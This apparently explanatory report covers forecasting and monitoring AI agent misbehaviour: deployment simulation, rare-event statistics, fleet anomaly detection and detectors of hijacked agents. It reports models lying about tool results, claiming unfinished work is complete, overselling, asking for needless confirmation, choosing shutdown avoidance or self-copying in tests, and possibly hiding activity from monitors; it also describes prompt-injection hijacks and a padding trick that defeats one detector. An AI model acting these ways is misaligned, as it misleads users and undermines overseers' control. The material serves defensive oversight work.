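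A few of the forecasts show why the average result was poor. All rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
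| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. It also forecast an 85% fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases. Where they changed less, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for predicting exact rates.

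OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A median error of that size is good enough for many decisions, but a developer that sees a reassuring forecast can't tell in advance whether it is one of the least accurate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the model's known rates, so any gap had to come from the environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with those to GPT-5.2's users, which showed the effect of the change in conversations.

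The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without this source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the software that generated the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the next forecasts should be much more accurate, which will be easy to check.

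Changes in conversations may be harder to correct for. For the typical kind of forbidden content or dishonesty, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions explain some of this variation. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help, but they can't show what people will ask once they discover what a new model can do.

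The simulation holds people's requests fixed, which is a particular problem for predicting abuse because abusers react to the model. If a new model is easier to trick into writing phishing emails, more people will ask it to, and the abuse rate will rise further than the simulation predicts. Misaligned actions depend less on who the users are, so forecasts of them should be more accurate.

Tests run before release can't reliably measure very rare harm. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fleet with 100 million sessions a week could produce nearly 500 harmful messages a week and stay below that limit, even if each session had only one message. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

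The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and if the audit had been in use then, it would have found this behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the audit finds rare misbehaviour.

Simulation largely avoids one weakness of ordinary tests, which is that models can recognise them. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore be less likely to distort the harm rates estimated from simulation.

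### Simulating agents and their tools

The main study covered very little agent activity because OpenAI excluded Codex, business accounts and the API, through which other companies build their own agents. It also excluded employees, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecasts above therefore cover the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

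Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. A new model may open a file that the old model didn't, and the old log won't contain that file's contents. Giving the new model real tools would solve this, but the model could then delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed nothing from outside, the simulator could run it on the copied code and return the actual output.

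A separate judge model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger one might still be able to tell them apart.

When the team re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic enough, at least for a model that behaves much like the one in the logs. The original session is less useful for simulating tools when a newer model approaches the task very differently, which is also when a forecast matters most. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

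OpenAI has since used the method on a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some flags are false alarms, so the amount of harm may not have halved. OpenAI also lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations for Astra.

### A version that outsiders can run

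Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to choose between models.

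*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied the same approach across more models. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. This is encouraging for external audits of chatbots, because outsiders usually can't see that reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories than in the rest. These six, which include lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete, are the most relevant to agents. They also make up most of the misaligned behaviour covered by the 3.6-fold average, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The figures were probably averaged in different ways, with a few very large errors dominating one of them. The sampled WildChat conversations are also a poor substitute for an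 agent's day-long session, because two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages. A public collection of agent sessions would be more useful, but *SWE-chat*, the largest source in Transluce's study, covers only coding.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, can forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied it to language models.

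A model's replies to the same request vary. If a request gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe. The chance that a request gets a harmful reply is called its elicitation probability, p. It measures how close the request comes to causing harm, so even a test with no harmful replies contains information about risk.

Next they convert each p into a score:

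ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Higher scores mean higher risk. For many distributions, the share of requests that score above ψ follows a simple rule once ψ is high enough:

ln(share of requests above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

This is a straight line, and Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment with n requests, they want the score that only one request in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives:

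ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The final step converts the score back into a probability:

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here goes through just these two points:

| Requests | Forecast chance of harm from the riskiest request |
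|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p by 1.5. A developer that sampled one reply per request would very probably have seen no harm in the test. In a deployment of a million requests, however, at least one request would probably cause harm in about one of every 15 attempts.

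The riskiest request is only part of the danger, since many slightly risky ones can add up. If each request i gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 requests has a chance p of one in 100,000 of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The expected harm rate per request is the average of p across all requests. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one failure by combining the measured values for ordinary requests with the extrapolated line for the riskiest ones.

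### How well the extrapolation works

To test the method on abuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

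The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. But the difference between one in a million and one in a billion matters to a developer planning for a billion requests.

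Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. When the researchers instead sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions, the forecasts were much closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This experiment was smaller and covered only substances for which harmful replies were fairly rare in the first 100 requests.

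They also forecast misaligned actions, using 100,000 different system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model chose between two actions in scenarios about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method. The improvement is modest, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from taking an action with real tools.

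### When the extrapolation fails

The forecast assumes the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion extends the line over six orders of magnitude instead of three. If the line bends even slightly, the error grows the further the line is extended.

A more serious problem arises when real use includes a rare kind of request that the test set happens to lack (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). In one of their experiments, 0.32% of requests were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 requests had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary requests, so the forecast can be far too low.

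This also happens outside artificial examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Anthropic's incidents were similar in that they happened only in the rare test environments that were mistakenly open to the internet.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict. They tested this on a simple agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training on the task cut it by a factor of 15. The new method had an advantage only after the researchers also calibrated the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training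 to 26. The largest language models they trained this way had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Extreme value forecasts require an accurate p for each test request, but estimating a p of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this to about 500 with importance sampling, which works like the weighting by chance of selection described earlier.

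Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely it is under the real model. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the real model. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a case, so the estimated harm rate is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

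Their results show that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when they took the model's most likely reply, but 74% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request. They also found that rewording a request could change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to real use.

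In work aimed at agents, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated even lower probabilities, down to one in a billion. Their method, described in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each of these estimates used only 128 samples once the copy was trained.

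The experiments used models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probability could be verified independently, such as whether certain tokens appeared. Long agent sessions would be much harder, because a transcript's weight is the product of the weights for all its tokens. If the altered model made each token 0.1% more likely, it would make a 100,000-token transcript about 10⁴³ times more likely, and a handful of samples could dominate the estimate. The method estimates the chance of failure for one fixed input, so a developer would also need to know how often agents receive that input.

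## What counts as an anomaly in a fleet of agents

Anomaly detection can find misbehaviour that nobody predicted, because it needs only a description of normal activity. Monitors and forecasts mostly cover harm that someone has already thought to look for. To detect anomalies, the operator records how its agents usually behave, sets a normal range (the baseline) for each measure, and investigates whatever falls outside it. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, considered this the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. But the study found that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better.

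### Unusual, forbidden and harmful

An anomaly is a departure from the baseline. A rule violation is a breach of an instruction or permission, and harm is damage to someone. Any of the three can occur without the other two.

| Example | Unusual? | Breaks a rule? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent retrieves a company's entire product catalogue, 100 items at a time | Yes | No | Probably not |
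| Employees paste working passwords into prompts that leave the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| A coding agent skips a review step that its team stopped caring about | No | Yes | Usually not |
| An agent deletes files it is allowed to delete, but another team needed them | No | No | Yes |
| An agent asked to summarise a support ticket copies login keys to an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The catalogue example comes from *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The agent makes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but few other sessions resemble its session.

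Leaked passwords at Uber were a harm too common to be an anomaly. Uber runs a detector on the AI agents that its employees use, and *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector found hundreds of passwords and access keys that people had accidentally shared outside the company. There were soon too many alerts for staff to review. Uber then added a simple check that looks for strings resembling passwords and blocks the prompt before it is sent. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97%. For a common and recognisable harm, a rule like this is better than an anomaly detector, which would come to treat the leaks as normal.

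At Uber, about 17% of the alerts that reached human reviewers correctly flagged attack-like behaviour by people who meant no harm, mostly the company's own security testers.

### Single events, context and groups

Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single event that is odd on its own, such as a call to the payroll system by an agent that has only ever managed calendars. One measure and one threshold are enough to catch it.

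A contextual anomaly is behavior that is unusual only in certain circumstances. Reading a server's access keys is ordinary if the user asked the agent to set up that server, but suspicious if the user asked for a summary of a ticket. A detector needs the user's prompt as well as the agent's commands to distinguish these sessions.

A collective anomaly is an abnormal group of events that are each normal on their own. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which customer-support agents pass one customer's problem from general support to technical support to account management, then back through technical support to account management. The account-management agents resolve 69% of cases themselves, send 24% to a manager and re-route 7%. These rates are all within their baseline, so their monitor reports normal operations. Only someone who follows the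 customer across all the teams would notice the loop. Agents that influence one another and abusers who spread their work over linked accounts can also produce collective anomalies.

### What to measure, and against which baseline

Most useful measures come straight from the logs. Each can change for an innocent reason.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | First use of a payments tool | The operator has just added the tool |
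| Data read | 4,000 customer records instead of 40 | An annual audit |
| Destinations contacted | A web address that no agent in the company has used | A new supplier |
| Refused permissions | 60 refusals in an hour | An expired password |
| Cost | Ten times the usual number of tokens | A very long contract to review |
| Run length | Nine hours instead of 20 minutes | A larger task |
| Messages between agents | Two agents in contact for the first time | A new workflow |

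Companies already sell detectors for many of these. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists excessive permission denials and attempts to extract data. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking which agents exchange messages and how often. Its companion page, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, warns against relying on technical measures such as speed and error rates, because subtle changes tend to appear first in the agent's choices, such as which tools it picks and how often it hands a problem to a person.

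The simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much a value normally varies. The distance from normal is then:

z = (today's value − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

If an agent usually reads 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 75 files has a z-score of 3.5. Google Cloud describes 3 and −3 as common thresholds, with anomalies falling above 3 or below −3.

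The operator also has to choose whose history to compare new activity against. SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, the manual for a commercial detector, describes scoring spending, tool use and working hours against each user's own past. This catches a thief who takes over a quiet account and reads 400 files a day, even if that number might be ordinary for the company as a whole. But it misses an employee who has copied 5,000 customer records every day since joining, because that behavior is unusual only compared with colleagues. A baseline for each agent can reveal that one agent has changed, even if many people use it. A company-wide baseline is best for new destinations and tools, because the first use by anyone in the company is informative.

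A mix of tools needs a different measure from a single number. *MI9* (2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. If P is the usual mix, Q is today's, and M is their average:

divergence = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical mixes of tool calls and 1 for mixes with no tools in common. Suppose 70% of an agent's calls usually read files, 25% run tests and 5% use the web. If today's shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, the divergence is 0.14. Whether that is alarming depends on how much the mix normally varies from day to day.

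What counts as an anomaly also depends on the task. *MI9* keeps separate baselines for separate goals, so that an agent doesn't trigger an alarm just by moving from fixing code to researching suppliers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly on one task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, to find out how much its behaviour varies. Without such runs, an operator may mistake an agent's ordinary inconsistency for a change in its behaviour.

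### Why 10,000 agents produce 200 false alarms a day

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 agents every day on 20 measures and flags any value so extreme that it would occur by chance once in 1,000 checks. Even if every agent behaves normally, the expected number of flags is:

10,000 × 20 × 1/1,000 = 200 a day

If 20 measures each flag ten agents in a fleet of 10,000, reading the 200 flags at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Each added measure brings more flags even when nothing is wrong, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Many of the flags may fall on the same agents, because a long session also tends to cost more and call more tools. About 198 agents would have at least one flag if the measures were independent, but only ten would if every measure ranked the agents the same way, so it makes sense to group flags by agent before anyone reads them.

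The real number of false alarms will usually be higher, because the operator must estimate each agent's normal range from limited data. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data. If daily values follow a bell curve, a threshold meant to flag one check in 1,000 produces about 530 false alarms a day with 28 days of history, and about 1,000 with 14. Many measures, including cost, also produce extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. Pooling the histories of similar agents helps with both problems.

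The operator can cut the false alarms to one a day by flagging only values that would occur once in 200,000 checks. On a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 3.1 standard deviations to 4.4. But an agent whose behaviour has shifted by four standard deviations would have a 34% chance of being flagged that day, down from 82%.

A method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 is less strict when there are many real anomalies. It limits the expected share of flags that are false instead of the number of false flags. The operator ranks all m results from most to least surprising and finds the largest k for which the kth result has a probability of at most k × q ÷ m, where q is the tolerable share of false flags. The operator then flags the top k results. With 200,000 checks and q = 10%, a day with 100 flags would have a threshold of one in 20,000, and about ten of the flags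 would be false. A false flag here means that nothing unusual happened, so the other 90 or so would be unusual but not necessarily harmful.

### Detecting a small rise across the fleet

Suppose the operator chooses a threshold of one in 10,000, which produces 20 false alarms on a normal day. Then a model update leads six more agents a day to probe systems they shouldn't, and the average number of daily alarms rises to 26. Each of the six looks much like the 20 false alarms, but the operator may still detect the rise in the total.

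If flags are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of its average, here √20, or 4.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the usual average of 20 therefore fires when there are more than 33 flags in a day. If the average rises to 26, the alarm fires on only 7.5% of days, so the operator would wait about 13 days on average for an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over several days:

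Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 20 − 3)

Here xₜ is today's number of flags, 20 is the normal average, and 3 is an allowance, usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect. The alarm fires when S exceeds 20. On normal days the allowance pulls the sum down towards zero. It can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't hide a later rise. When the average is 26, the sum grows by about three a day and passes 20 in about a week. For example:

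| Day | Flags | Flags minus 23 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | +5 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 31 | +8 | 13 |
| 5 | 25 | +2 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | +1 | 16 |
| 7 | 28 | +5 | 21: alarm |

No single day exceeded 33, so the daily alarm would not have gone off that week. The chart detected the change faster without using a looser threshold. At the normal average, it would raise a false alarm only once every few years, compared with about once a year for the daily alarm. But the chart is slower to react to a sudden jump. A single day with 40 flags would set off the daily alarm but add only 17 to the chart's sum, so an operator should run both.

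These figures assume that flags are independent, which is optimistic because one faulty script can trigger dozens at once and activity falls at weekends. If the real standard deviation were nine instead of 4.5, the chart would raise a false alarm about once a month, so the operator should set the threshold using its own past data. It must also adjust for growth, because a fleet that grew by 30% would go from 20 flags to 26 with no change in how its agents behave.

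### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial system of this kind, Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in late 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses logs in three layers:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the sessions for outliers, so that most ordinary traffic goes no further.
2. A language model reads the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why.
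3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, their settings and the history of those settings within the session.

The system looks for misuse of tools, abuse of identities and permissions, failures that spread from one step or agent to another, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of resources. Because these are mostly known threats, the system searches for particular kinds of misbehaviour as well as anomalies. A separate Google product looks for signs of conventional hacking, such as connections to known malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

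Google says the analysis doesn't slow the agents down, because it runs separately from them, but this also means it can't block an action. It covers only agents that run on Google's own platform, use Google's Python development kit, store their logs in the United States and record prompts and responses. Other agents don't appear in the list of agents that a customer could monitor, so the customer needs its own inventory to find them.

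The overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate for any layer. These rates matter most for the first layer, because the language model never reads a session that the statistical checks pass as normal. Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. Google hasn't published how often findings with a score of, say, 0.9 are real anomalies, and a real anomaly may still be harmless.

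Google has published one measurement, for a detector it added in December to catch agents that generate large amounts of needless text. In simulated reviews of legal documents, the detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate work, according to *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is an improvement, but it was measured in a simulation and concerns cost more than safety. The article also doesn't say how many legitimate sessions were tested, so it's unclear how strong the false-alarm result is. With 100 such sessions, the rule of three would still allow an additional false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

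### How detectors perform on agent transcripts

Uber's detector has had the most informative test in real use, on more than 10,000 sessions a day. A cheap language model screens each session. A stronger model then investigates the suspicious ones and can consult the tools' source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks.

Li and colleagues first tested the detector on 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks. It caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. But in daily use, 49% of the alerts that reached Uber's reviewers were false, many of them set off by long sessions with large codebases. The two results are compatible, because even with no false alarms in 260 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, or about 115 false alarms in 10,000 sessions.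 Nobody knows what share of attacks the detector catches in daily use.

The cheap first stage also missed some attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the stronger model, recall rose from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms and a 29% increase in cost. Google's system has a similar design, so its first layer may miss some attacks in the same way.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tests several detectors on agents that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It reports that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in earlier evaluations, far more than in real traffic, so it calculates precision for a fleet in which 2% of sessions are hijacked. The table gives results for 831 attacked and 825 harmless test sessions from AgentDrift, a collection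 of synthetic agent sessions.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model of tool counts and behaviour | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Small neural network that reads the order of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor, using Llama 3.3 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

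The simple statistical model does well by a standard measure, scoring a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. But at this attack rate it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one, and about 250 if one session in 1,000 were an attack. An earlier detector did even worse, flagging 66.7% of harmless sessions, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026).

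Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. One that read the full text had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, but it had mostly learned the templates used to generate the sessions. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, did much better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.8% and a precision of 32%. Its false-alarm rate was eight times higher on AgentDrift, so an operator has to measure the rate on its own traffic rather than rely on a published figure.

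Attackers may also be able to manipulate the measures. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious instructions cut the simple model's recall from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned that tool outputs in hijacked sessions tend to be short. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent, but there is no obvious reason they wouldn't.

Most of these detectors were trained on examples of attacks, so they aren't pure anomaly detectors. A detector trained only on normal activity would probably do worse on these attacks, though it might do better on new ones.

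### When the baseline is missing or wrong

A model update can make baselines out of date immediately. Suppose a new model works 30% longer on each task, and each agent's run length normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%. The update raises every agent's run length by three standard deviations, so a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations would flag nearly half of the 10,000 agents for run length alone. AWS recommends recalculating baselines regularly, weekly for agents that change often and monthly or less often for stable ones, and showing model updates alongside anomalies.

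Regular recalculation can hide slow changes, though. If agents ask for extra permissions 1% more often each day, each day's rate is only about 15% above the average for the previous four weeks, which is well within normal variation for many measures. After 100 days the rate has risen 2.7-fold without triggering an alarm. The operator should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from a period it has examined closely, and compare new activity with both.

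A better test of an update is to leave some randomly chosen agents on the old model for a while and compare them with the updated agents over the same days. Changes in customers' requests affect both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them. The group left on the old model has to be fairly large. If 10,000 agents produce 20 flags a day on the old model and the new model raises that rate by 30%, a two-week test with 1,000 agents left on the old model would produce about 28 flags in that group and 328 among the updated agents. The test would detect the rise at the usual 5% significance level only about a quarter of the time. An even split would produce about 140 and 182 flags and detect it about 65% of the time, but half of the customers would have to wait for the new model. Someone must still read a sample of the flagged sessions to learn whether the difference is harmful.

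New agents have no history, and many agents exist for only one task. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), one security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The article also covers a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products. Nearly half of the security professionals surveyed said their organisations were not at all effective at keeping baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective.

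*MI9* proposes borrowing a baseline from agents with similar goals and using cautious thresholds until the new agent has enough history. For short-lived agents, the baseline has to be set for the task or for the program that starts them. Borrowing works less well when the new agent has different tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from their detectors to imitate a fleet in which every tool is new, the simple model's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% and the neural network's from 4.5% to 74%. This problem is at least partly fixable, since training the neural network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

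The hardest case is a fleet that misbehaves from the start, because its baseline includes the misbehaviour. Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions. A detector trained on those sessions would treat overselling as normal and might instead flag an unusually candid agent. Comparing agents on the same task can help if they use different models. If nine agents process refunds without opening the customer's other records and one opens them every time, the difference is visible on the first day. But if all ten run on the same model, they may all open those records. The operator then needs a standard from outside the fleet, such as a written rule, a record of how people did the task, or human labels on a random sample of sessions.

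Even a clean baseline won't reveal an agent that behaves normally until a particular moment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is built into a model and stays inactive until a specific trigger appears. *Signals in the Noise* raises the concern that a sufficiently capable AI could deliberately keep its activity within the normal range. An operator can make this harder by keeping its thresholds and some of its measures secret from the agents, but it can't treat a lack of anomalies as evidence that no agent is doing this.

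## Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

Agents in a fleet often misbehave together. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and they usually share instructions and tools, and sometimes stored notes, so a flaw that leads one agent to break a rule can lead thousands to break it. Agents that read one another's work can also copy a bad example. Both make the harm rate harder to estimate, because the usual formulas treat sessions as independent.

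The remedy depends on the cause. If a badly worded instruction makes every agent skip a safety check, separating the agents won't help, and the operator has to rewrite the instruction. If the agents copy a shortcut from a shared file, removing the file may stop the spread. The two cases can look identical in a simple count of harmful sessions.

### How many independent agents a fleet is worth

The correlation within a group, written ρ (rho), measures how much the behaviour of one agent reveals about another agent in the same group. It is 0 if agents misbehave independently and 1 if each group misbehaves either entirely or not at all. If a share p of all agents misbehaves, then:

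chance that an agent misbehaves, given that another in its group does = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, this chance is 10.9%, about eleven times the ordinary rate.

Correlation makes the number of misbehaving agents swing more widely. In a group of m independent agents, the variance of that number is m × p × (1 − p). With correlation, each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds another ρ × p × (1 − p), so the total is:

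variance = m × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys of households and other clusters. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is how many independent agents would estimate the rate equally well. Suppose a fleet has 25,600 agents in 100 groups of 256, with ρ = 0.1:

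design effect = 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5

effective sample size = 25,600 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 966

At a true rate of 1%, 256 of these agents would misbehave on average. If they were independent, the number would fall between about 225 and 287 in 95% of cases. The design effect widens that range to roughly 95 to 417, so a jump from 256 to 400 could easily be chance. If none misbehaved, the rule of three would give a cautious upper limit of about 1 in 320 on the true rate, compared with 1 in 8,500 if the operator treated all the agents as independent.

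Adding agents to the same groups barely raises the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. Ten times as many agents in the same 100 groups would raise it only from 966 to 996. Even a tiny correlation matters in large groups, since a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of 11 in groups of 10,000.

An operator can estimate ρ from its logs by measuring how much the number of misbehaving agents varies between groups. In the example, each group has 2.56 misbehaving agents on average, and chance alone would give a variance of about 2.5. A variance of 67 would imply a design effect of 26.5. Choosing the groups is harder, because an agent may share a model with the whole fleet, instructions with one customer's agents, and a folder with six others. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation for each grouping. It may also not know everything its agents share,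 as OpenAI discovered in 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

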